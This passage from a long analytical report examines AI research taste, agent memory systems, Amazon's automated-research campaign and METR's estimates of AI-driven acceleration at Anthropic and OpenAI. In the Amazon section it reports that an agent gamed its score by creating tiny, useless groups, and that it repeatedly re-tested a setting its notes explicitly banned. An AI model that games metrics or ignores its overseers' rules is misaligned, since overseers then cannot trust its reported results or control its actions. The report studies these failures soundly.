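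Anyone who builds a test from published work has to make sure that the answers weren't in the model's training data. One commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, which tests models on proposing follow-up experiments, described a way to check. The tester gives the model only a paper's title and authors and asks for as many details as it can recall. The guesses of a model trained before the paper came out show how much anyone could infer from the title. A model that does much better than this has probably memorised the paper.

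### METR's judgement tasks

Setting a direction includes deciding what to measure. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR researchers then scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. But the same article says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

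Both statements can be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being one its staff would want to use. In that case, the models have improved a good deal in a year but still fall short of practical value. The result does not show how much of this shortfall is a general weakness in designing evaluations. A capable outsider might also design a sound evaluation that METR didn't need, because they may not know which evaluations METR already has or has tried and abandoned.

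In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Missing local knowledge doesn't explain this well, because a judge needs only the argument and a general education. METR had already used a test of this type, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September (METR 2026). That dataset relies on experts' ratings because there is no other way to establish the right answer, so it shares TASTE's main weakness.

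Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, had similar trouble in practice. When METR (2026) tested it in June, it solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set, as Newsroom America reports. People disagree about why. The employees' tasks may require better judgement, but they may also depend on facts about OpenAI that were missing from the request.

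### Is research taste local?

TASTE excludes most local knowledge. The judges came from a research fellowship and an independent research centre, and they assessed plans for projects that had no access to Anthropic's internal tools or data. They were instructed not to mark down an idea because they knew of unpublished work on it. If people really do better than models on this test, their advantage can't come from knowing how one laboratory works.

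General research skill most likely explains the agreement, though a shared outlook could produce some of it. The ten judges belong to a small field whose members read the same papers and talk to one another, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may not represent other safety researchers. But an outlook shared across a field is not specific to one laboratory, and a model could learn it from enough examples.

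Recordings of the judges' discussions show why they disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21% they put different weight on importance, novelty and feasibility. In 17% one of the judges had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work.

Disagreements about how well a technique will work are where a laboratory's own history could help most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an idea looks from the published literature to have a 30% chance of working. The laboratory tried it last year and the trial failed. A trial of that quality would fail 25% of the time even if the idea were good, and 95% of the time if it were bad. The chance that the idea works is now:

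(0.30 × 0.25) ÷ (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 10%

An outsider would choose this idea over one with a 20% chance, while an insider would choose the one with a 20% chance. The insider chooses better because they know a local fact, and a model that has read about the trial could make the same choice.

However, the record has to describe how good the trial was. If the trial was so rough that a good idea would have failed 70% of the time, the chance falls only to 24%, and the outsider's preference was still right. The person who ran the trial may remember that it was hurried and done in a bad week, while the log contains only a low score. Laboratories that want models to help choose projects would benefit from recording why each abandoned idea failed and how seriously anyone had tried it.

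Other local facts are easier to supply. A model can read a budget and a list of current projects, which would show whether a promising project needs more chips than the laboratory has left this quarter or whether another team is already halfway through it. Local skill may still matter, for example in a research leader's feel for which small-scale results will hold up in that laboratory's largest models. None of the tests above measures this skill, because none compares how insiders and equally skilled outsiders judge the same laboratory's proposals.

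A laboratory could run an inexpensive test by collecting proposals it funded two years ago and asking new researchers and a model to predict which ones succeeded. Both would make predictions once with the public literature of the time and once with the laboratory's records up to that date. Long-serving researchers would already know the outcomes, but the laboratory could use their written predictions from the time if it had kept them. The funded projects would be an unrepresentative sample of proposals, since somebody had already judged them promising.

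### Learning taste from examples

The results above only partly support the usual account that researchers acquire taste over many years of watching projects succeed and fail. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study had experience, but it did not help them predict which published method would perform better.

One reason may be that a person sees few outcomes. A researcher who finishes four projects a year has 40 results to learn from after a decade, plus whatever they pick up from colleagues and papers. Wen and colleagues trained their model on 6,000 comparisons. The model's success is the best evidence here that training can put at least one part of taste into a model's weights. o3 stayed near chance even with the same tool for finding papers, so reading did not substitute for training. But o3 is now an old model, and a current one might make better use of the papers it finds.

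Baig and colleagues instead tried to teach models taste by putting examples of the researchers' judgements in the context. This helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3 scored highest, at 66%, when given both the examples and the judges' instructions. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to check which techniques a particular researcher liked. If a laboratory gave a frozen model its past funding decisions, the model might similarly learn to guess what the director prefers. That would be useful for getting a proposal approved, but not necessarily for judging whether the project is good.

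The choice of training signal matters for the same reason. Training on experts' preferences would pass on their shared mistakes, and training on citations could teach a model to favour fashionable topics. Baig and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they prepared their proposals. They judged that selecting the ones most like human work improved quality but reduced originality.

Results are a more reliable signal, but published results leave out most failures. A laboratory could train a model on records of its own failures, which an outside developer would not have. The model's weights would then combine general skill with experience specific to that laboratory.

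## Whether written notes can replace months of experience

A researcher who has spent six months in a laboratory remembers much of what happened there without trying, but an AI model has to read notes about its earlier sessions unless its developer trains it further. In 2026, several groups tested how well such notes work, and a few companies ran research agents long enough to see how useful the agents' notes were.

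### Five ways to carry experience forward

| Method | How it works | What the model loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The model rereads the full record of earlier work | Little at first, but the important parts become harder to pick out as the record grows | Reading everything again each time |
| Summaries | The model condenses the record when it gets too long | Details that seemed unimportant, often including the reasons for a decision | Extra writing, and mistakes that later summaries repeat |
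| Note files | The model or a person keeps a list of lessons that every session loads | Anything that nobody thought to write down | Keeping the notes short and correct |
| Searchable archive | The system stores old records and retrieves those that look relevant | Whatever the search misses | Building and searching the archive |
| Periodic retraining | The developer trains the weights further on the laboratory's records | Older knowledge, which fades as training continues | Computing time, and repeating the training for each new base model |

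Rereading old records soon uses a lot of tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each task leaves a 20,000-token record and the model reads all the earlier records once before each new task. Over 40 tasks, it reads 20,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 15.6 million tokens of old records. Notes of 500 tokens per task would reduce this to 390,000. In one set of tests in *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), agents needed 5.42 million input tokens with the full history, 2.13 million with an indexed set of notes, and 1.69 million when the system also checked facts in the working environment while preparing the notes.

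A full history can also confuse a model. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents that run experiments to improve two large ranking models. When the agents received the whole unstructured history of their experiments, about a third of the edits they wrote were malformed. The developers replaced the history with a list headed "What Didn't Work" and a few recent successes. They changed several other things at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the shorter history helped.

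Retraining removes the need to reread notes, but it causes forgetting. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) measures forgetting with a half-life, the number of later tasks after which accuracy on a task falls below half its original level. If a model gets 90% of a set of questions right just after training on them, 60% after training on another set and 40% after a third, the half-life is two. With ordinary training, the half-life was one or two tasks on all three datasets. The best single technique against forgetting extended it to between 4 and 11 tasks, and the best combinations extended it to between 19 and 44, but accuracy kept falling.

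### What happens when a model rewrites its notes

Many memory systems have the model turn its experience into general lessons and revise them as it goes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the same 19. When it wrote its lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, it still solved every puzzle.

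The fall from 19 to 10 may exaggerate the damage, because GPT-5.4 doesn't solve the same puzzle on every attempt and the test used puzzles it had just solved. In a more reliable repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, the model solved an average of 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of note-taking and 38.5% after ten.

The original solutions were correct, so the rewriting introduced the errors. The model grouped puzzles with different rules, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew broad lessons from a narrow set of examples. It based each new version of the notes on the last, so mistakes in early versions carried over into later ones.

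Stronger models had the same problem when they could inspect, revise and delete their own notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, reached 80% with them and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain, rising from 40% to 58% and then falling to 48%.

The simplest remedy is to keep the original records. In several of Zhang and colleagues' tests, giving the model raw records of past attempts worked about as well as giving it lessons. Agents that could choose mostly kept the raw records, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn everything into lessons. But a laboratory's records eventually become too long for any model's context window, so the agent has to search them or rely on a summary.

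### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experience makes a system better at its next task, rather than whether it can recall a fact. In each of its six task sequences, the tasks share a hidden structure that the instructions don't describe and that a model could not know from its training, so a system has to discover it while working.

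In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The column "vrf" records whether a purchase is verified, and prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these details needs fewer queries to answer later questions.

A strong model may score well throughout without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its memory of earlier tasks and once with a complete reset before every task. The difference between the two scores is the gain. They then divide it by the room for improvement, so that sequences with different scoring scales can be compared:

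normalised gain = (average score with memory − average score without memory) ÷ (maximum score − average score without memory)

The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each database question, and a correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 that the agent used. Suppose an agent answers every question correctly, using nine queries per question without memory and six with it. Its average scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so its normalised gain is (0.6 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 33%. A better model that needs three queries with or without memory scores 0.8 but has a gain of zero.

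The highest average gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. Applying the formula to its total scores shows how much the gain varied between sequences:

| Sequence | Length | Hidden structure | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | The full set of channels, including those that are silent for now | 24% |
| Bug fixing | 19 issues in two projects | Where the relevant code is and how to test it | 23% |
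| Disease studies | 20 datasets from five studies | The factors that affect survival in every study | 7% |
| Database questions | 40 questions | What the tables and columns mean | 25% |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponents' fixed strategies | 3% |
| Sales forecasts | 12 years | Growth rates and the effect of prices | 71% |

Written lessons may explain little of the large gain in sales forecasting. Each year the agent received only one shop's figures for the previous year, but it kept its files from year to year. If it had saved the earlier figures, it had more data to forecast from, and it could also reuse its forecasting code.

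Other systems kept notes or searched an archive:

| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of all six sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0, a searchable store of memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
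| Note file | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each task | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Note file | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. The results support this for note files and ACE, but Mem0 did as well as the full history when both used GPT-5.4. On bug fixing, the closest of the six to AI research, Mem0's normalised gain was about 27%, compared with 7% for the full history. Each system had only five runs, so this difference could be due to chance. Four of the 12 systems tested did worse at bug fixing with memory than without it.

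No system could reach a gain of 100%. The maximum score for the database sequence requires the agent to answer every question correctly without looking at the database, and the maximum for bug fixing requires it to repair every bug in one step. Asawa and colleagues give no scores for people, so the benchmark can't show whether a gain of 25% is less than an engineer would get from the same experience.

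The tested models also have stronger successors. In June, Parth Asawa said in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026) that Anthropic's Fable had beaten Opus and Sonnet on the benchmark when managing its own context. This suggests that good note-keeping is partly a general skill that training can improve. But Asawa did not say whether Fable had the largest gain or only the highest score, and a more capable model could score higher without learning more.

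### When the facts change

Halfway through the database sequence, the data changes. For example, a new column contains the current electronics prices, but the old column stays in place. The agent is told that the database has changed and gets feedback when its answers are wrong. According to Asawa, models still struggled to accept that what they had learned might be out of date.

Agents can also change their minds too quickly. In the sales sequence, one agent twice overreacted to its latest result, although it had years of earlier ones to draw on. It had just scored 0.945 but decided its forecasts for a bed frame in New York had been too high, so it cut them to about 230 a year for the next five years. Its score slipped to 0.936, and it then forecast sales rising from 321 to 580 over five years.

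A third agent had useful notes and did not apply them. By the fifteenth dataset in the disease sequence, its notes contained evidence from three earlier studies, but it treated 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to some other study and gave all of them the same survival estimate.

In a later talk, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa suggested that models may be too confident in what they have written down, which would make note files harder to revise than a plain history. The scores partly fit this. On the first task after a change, Sonnet 4.6 with a note file carried over the most from before the change, while the full history and Claude Code were better at picking up new information. A laboratory whose methods change every month needs to both keep what it has learned and pick up what is new.

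How much notes help also depends on what the agent does next. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task sequence in coding, research and reasoning. In the first, later tasks deliberately reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while in the second, nothing guarantees any overlap. Differences between memory designs were clear only in the first kind. In the second, and on new tasks outside the sequence, notes often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

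These results are fairly encouraging for routine work in one codebase, where the same files and commands recur. They are less encouraging for a project that takes a laboratory in a new direction, because the agent then has to recognise which of its old lessons still apply.

### Twelve weeks of automated research at Amazon

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a 630-line script called autoresearch in early 2026. It has an agent edit the program that trains a small language model, run the program for five minutes on one chip, keep the edit if the score improves, and then try another. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the agent is improving a much smaller model, not itself.

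Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, report what happened when Amazon's book-recommendation team adapted this loop for its own systems. The campaign lasted twelve weeks, including some manual engineering at the start, and covered more than 220 experiments on two systems:

| | Finding similar books | Sorting books into groups |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | A list of numbers for each book, so that books bought by the same customers lie close together | A code for each book, so that similar books share the first parts of their codes |
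| Experiments | More than 60 | More than 150 |
| Time per experiment | 9–19 hours on several chips | 6–52 minutes on one chip |
| Score | How often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books | Average similarity within groups, with most weight on the broadest groups |
| Engineers' version | 3.79%, after four engineer-weeks | 0.348, after two or three days |
| Best version from the loop | 6.90% | 0.735 |

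An experiment on the first system cost about 760 times as much as one on the second, so the team added two agents to prevent waste. The loop for the first system worked as follows:

1. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the instructions, the best training script so far and summaries of recent experiments, and writes a new script.
2. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, repairs faults that would waste the run.
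3. The script trains a model, and a program that the agents can't change scores it.
4. The system keeps the script if the score has improved enough, and records the result.
5. If the best score has barely improved over five experiments, a third agent, also running on Opus 4.6, suggests a new direction in a few sentences.

The main memory was a text file called program.md, which held the instructions and the findings so far. The team moved it to permanent storage so that each new run started with the findings from earlier ones. For the second system, a person added constraints and known results to the file between runs.

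The improvements were large, though the 6.90% comes from the most favourable of 11 evaluation dates. The average across all 11 was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the engineers' score. The first agent alone reached only 4.17%. The best score rose to 5.48% after the team added the agent that repairs scripts, and to 6.90% after it added the one that suggests directions. But experiments and notes also accumulated throughout, so Chandran and colleagues can't say exactly how much each agent contributed. Both systems' scores come from past data, and tests with real customers were still under way.

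One of the agent's successes depended on statistics about the data in program.md. The engineers' version of the system covered only about 17% of the catalogue, because it had no purchase data for the other books. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed the gap and, without being asked, devised a way to place those books using their text, which extended coverage to nearly the whole catalogue. Chandran and colleagues think that without the statistics, the agent would have kept optimising the 17% indefinitely.

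### What the agents kept repeating

The file was less successful at preventing known mistakes. Training the second system for 100 epochs (passes through the data) had made it fit the training examples too closely, which is called overfitting. The file included the note "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test," but the agent re-tested it at least six times across several runs, reasoning that the circumstances were different. On the first system, about five experiments used configurations that the record already listed as failures. Each took 9 to 19 hours on several chips, for a total of about 45 to 95 hours.

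These repeats made up at most about 8% of experiments on the first system. Chandran and colleagues believe that the file made repeats less common, but they did no comparable run without it, so the size of the effect is unknown. The agent's excuse had some basis, since a number of epochs that is too many for one design may suit another, and a person might reasonably try again after a major change. The note would have been more useful if it had included the design that failed and what would justify another test.

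People stepped in for several reasons. In one run, 11 experiments in a row failed because the scoring program ran out of time, and the agent had not solved the problem when someone intervened. The agent also found that it could raise the second system's score by creating very small groups, which were useless for browsing, so the team added a limit and other measures to stop this. When no experiment in 15 runs met all three criteria at once, a person designed a solution outside the model.

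People also changed the second system's data, and its best score came after they combined the books' text with customers' behaviour. But the agent had already raised the score from 0.348 to 0.691 before they changed direction, almost nine tenths of the total improvement. On the first system, the change of direction came from a frozen model given the history, which suggested that the problem was how the system represented its input. The score then rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments. The case is therefore weak evidence that only a person with months of experience can tell when a line of work is exhausted.

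### Recording, finding and acting on a lesson

Notes can fail if nobody recorded the lesson properly, if the agent doesn't find it when it matters, or if the agent finds it but acts wrongly.

| Failure | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | GPT-5.4's puzzle lessons lost the conditions under which they applied | Keep the original records beside the notes |
| Finding | The agent in the disease studies did not connect its notes with 28 patient groups | Attach each note to the code or data it concerns |
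| Ignoring a valid lesson | Amazon's agent repeatedly tested 100 epochs | Have a program enforce the rule |
| Following an outdated lesson | Agents relied on old facts after the database changed | Record when the lesson held, and check it before use |

Failures to record are probably the easiest to reduce. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent records every experiment on a fixed form that includes the reason for it, the exact change, the computing budget and the result. It must read this log at the start of each session. A form like this preserves conditions that a one-line lesson would leave out, but it can't include anything the agent didn't notice.

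Failures to find a note are harder to identify, because an agent that ignores a note may have seen it and dismissed it. At Amazon, a simple program that rejected any script with 100 epochs would have helped. Better search would not have, because the agent's excuses suggest that it had already seen the ban.

*CoReMem* (2026) suggests that agents may ignore notes that would save them work, or follow notes that don't apply, because developers train them to solve each task from scratch. Telling agents to follow their notes more strictly would reduce the first mistake but make the second more common.

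*MemDev-Bench* (2026) shows the second mistake in real codebases. It examines 76 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory, so notes could only do harm. Among the failed attempts of five memory systems, it found 115 cases in which a note had visibly misled the agent. Agents copied old solutions whose assumptions did not fit, or made larger changes than the task needed. Some kept following a note after new evidence had contradicted it. Often the agent had already found the right files. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty, which is that a stored procedure can suit the type of task and still rest on an assumption that is no longer true.

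Written notes appear able to replace experience for many local facts. The agents in *Auto-RecSys* (2026), which run experiments on recommendation models, keep a playbook for each model with the relevant files, commands that work, hardware requirements and known dead ends. An engineer learns much the same things in the first weeks of a job. The agents' experiments became more reliable as the playbooks matured.

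The evidence is weaker for judgement about when a lesson applies, but the failures there don't show that the models needed months of experience. Amazon's agent ignored a plain written ban six times, and inexperience probably doesn't explain that, because a newcomer could follow such a ban. The agent's weakness in using notes would affect its work in any laboratory, and better general training could reduce it. None of these tests shows whether notes can pass on local skill, such as a feel for which training runs will recover, because none compares an agent that has good notes with a person who has done the work for months.

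### Notes compared with changes to the weights

Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that updates its weights, so their results don't show whether retraining would work better. Asawa expects that it eventually will, because changing the weights affects how a model explores and what it expects, while notes will become harder to manage as they accumulate. In June he predicted good results from retraining in 2027, perhaps sooner, but said it was at a much earlier stage than memory systems.

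The closest evidence for changing a model's weights comes from the studies of judgement by Spangher and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which training helped more than written criteria or access to papers. But both studies used at least thousands of examples, and a single team's 220 experiments may be too few to teach a model much without also making it forget other things.

A laboratory could test whether notes can replace experience. It could train one copy of a model on six months of the laboratory's records, give another copy the same records as notes and a searchable archive, and set both copies problems from the seventh month. A researcher who had worked there for those six months and an equally skilled newcomer with access to the archive could attempt the same problems. If the trained copy and the researcher both did clearly better than the other two, this would suggest that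 they had learned something from experience that the others did not get from the records.

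## What models already do inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI use frozen models that can read much of the companies' code, logs and documents. Neither company has set up this use as an experiment on local knowledge, so the evidence consists of output figures, staff surveys, accounts of single jobs and one outside assessment. The evidence that the work has become faster is fairly good, but it is harder to tell how much of the speedup depends on what the people directing the models know.

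### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the company's progress has sped up and how much of the change is due to AI. The work lasted from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models.

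Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
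| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the other assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the true uncertainty is wider.

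METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, which would mean AI alone had raised the rate about 1.8-fold. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. If so, AI sped up research partly by reducing the need to choose the right experiment in advance.

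Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The public version also gives no separate figures for the stages of training a model, so outsiders can't tell which research tasks have sped up most. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes a finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

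### Code and repairs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now roughly as good.

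Two of the examples concern local knowledge. In the first, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Claude had no memory of the cluster and evidently didn't need any, but it could tell at once from the crashes whether each guess was right, which it could not have done with a silent failure.

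In the second example, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says fixing other people's bugs is slow because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. On work like this, a frozen model may have an advantage over a newcomer, and perhaps over most insiders, since nobody knows every part of a large codebase.

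Anthropic chose these examples, so they don't show how often such jobs fail. More broadly, it reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the user had not needed to correct the agent. Staff may also have learned which tasks to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the model had not improved.

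### How GPT-5.6 Sol trained Luna

OpenAI's best-known example is a larger job. In July 2026, the company said that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI called the prompt "fairly under-specified". A researcher told Sol to find the right training configurations, pick suitable chips, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly, without specifying which configurations or chips to use.

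Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, then explained that most of the training configuration already existed, because the company had used it to post-train Sol. The new work was to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job, so a model had designed less of the training than it first seemed. Liu estimated that this work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers about two more weeks.

People had therefore already made most of the difficult choices, such as how to post-train a model of this family. They had also decided to create Luna and written the prompt. But one would expect experience at the company to help with adapting its private configuration to a new model and getting the job to run on its cluster. Sol seems to have managed this because the results of that experience were in files it could find and read. This is good evidence that a frozen model can use local knowledge once people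 have turned it into working code, though we learn little from it about whether Sol could have written the first configuration.

OpenAI reports that its researchers' daily use of model output more than doubled during internal testing of Sol, and that they ran more experiments and submitted more pull requests. The company acknowledges that these figures don't measure research progress directly.

### What a twelvefold speed-up would imply

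In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that their work went about 12 times as fast, on average, with the company's best internal model. Economists and AI researchers call such a figure uplift: how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. If it were accurate, Amdahl's law, which Kapoor and Narayanan applied to open-ended research, would limit how much work still goes at the old pace. For a tenfold speed-up, all the old work together has to fit into a tenth of its former time, so at most a tenth of it can still go at human pace. For a twelvefold speed-up, the limit is a twelfth, and it is lower still if the work that AI speeds up takes any time at all:

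| Speed-up of the work AI helps with | Share of old work still at human pace | Hours in a former 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| 50 times | 6.5% | 2.6 |
| 100 times | 7.4% | 3.0 |
| No time needed | 8.3% | 3.3 |

Choosing projects, discussing results and reviewing code would all have to fit into about three hours of the old week, unless AI had sped them up too. That is believable for choosing projects, because Owen's interviewees spent little separate time on it. It is less believable for the rest, especially since Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck.

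There are other reasons to doubt the figure. It comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and Brinsa reports that METR treated it as very loose evidence. People tend to overestimate in self-reports, and in METR's 2025 trial developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was fourfold, for projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

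The mix of tasks also changes, because people do more of whatever AI has made faster. In an invented example, a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on the old kind of work, three times as fast as before, and 20 hours on dashboards and small tools that would have taken 420 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 60 + 420 = 480 hours, so the researcher truthfully reports a twelvefold speed-up. But nobody would have spent 420 hours on those tools. If an hour of building tools by hand is worth a tenth as much as an hour of the old work, the week's output was worth 60 + 42 = 102 hours of the old work, and useful output rose about 2.6-fold.

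### Cotra's inference from faster progress

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reached a similar figure from a different direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubled rate of progress and works back to how much AI must be helping researchers:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Growth in compute has not accelerated, so methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, partly because AI may not have caused all of the change.
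2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, the uplift to labour has to be the square of the result, or four to nine times.
3. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find. After several months of faster progress, it takes more labour to keep up the same pace, so today's uplift may be about tenfold.

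Tenfold here means every researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

Squaring makes the answer sensitive to the starting figure. If compute had supplied 40% of the old rate of progress and better methods 60%, then for the total to double, methods have to improve (2 − 0.4) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.7 times as fast. Squaring that gives an uplift of about seven. If the total rises only 1.4-fold, as METR found when it included all developers, the same steps give less than three. Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift fits well with what Anthropic's staff report. But the same assessment could have led to much lower estimates, so the match adds only a little support to either figure.

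### Kwa's inference from code output

Thomas Kwa, also at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. Kwa (2026) treats research output as a combination of code and everything else a researcher produces. If coding used to take a share β of the time and code output has risen by a factor of *M*, the simplest model gives:

uplift = *M*^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The calculation sets β to one half, roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable. It assumes that AI helps only with coding, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

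One might expect the answer to depend on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. It hardly does, because researchers would then divide their time differently, and a different speed-up in coding would be needed to explain the same eightfold output:

| Code and other work | Implied speed-up of coding | Implied share of time spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is of limited use without the other | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
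| Intermediate case | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Each can largely replace the other | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The assumption that new code is worth as much as old code is weaker. If AI speeds up unimportant code far more than important code, Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial, the range falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. People may also write code because it has become fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree.

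Kwa's model also shows a limit of Amdahl's law, which assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If half the job became eight times faster and the mix stayed the same, the whole job would be only 1.8 times faster, and code output would rise by no more than that. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so the mix must have changed a lot. A large uplift could therefore be possible even if more than a twelfth of the old tasks stayed at human pace, as long as the extra code partly substituted for them. For example, a researcher who can easily run fifty experiments may not need to think as hard about which one to run.

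Kwa's figure of 2.5 and Cotra's of 10 conflict less than they appear to, because Kwa's covers coding agents in the second quarter, while Cotra's covers every kind of help and stronger models in October. Both figures describe how much faster a researcher's work gets, without addressing what the researcher knows.

### What the staff supply

The people who direct these models have usually worked at the lab for months or years. They choose which problem to hand over, put the relevant facts in the prompt, notice when the model goes wrong and decide whether to accept the result. In doing so, they can give the model knowledge specific to the lab. The observed speed-up comes from the model and these experienced staff working together, so it doesn't show that their knowledge has become unnecessary.

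A laboratory could be 12 times faster and still depend entirely on what its researchers have learned on the job. Amdahl's law doesn't measure this dependence, because it only accounts for time. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare two training methods and adds, "Use the March test set, because the February one has duplicates." The sentence takes ten seconds to write, but the researcher may have learned about the duplicates from a ruined experiment in February. If the agent then does three days' work in an hour, the researcher's share of the time is close to zero, yet the comparison would have been worthless without that instruction.

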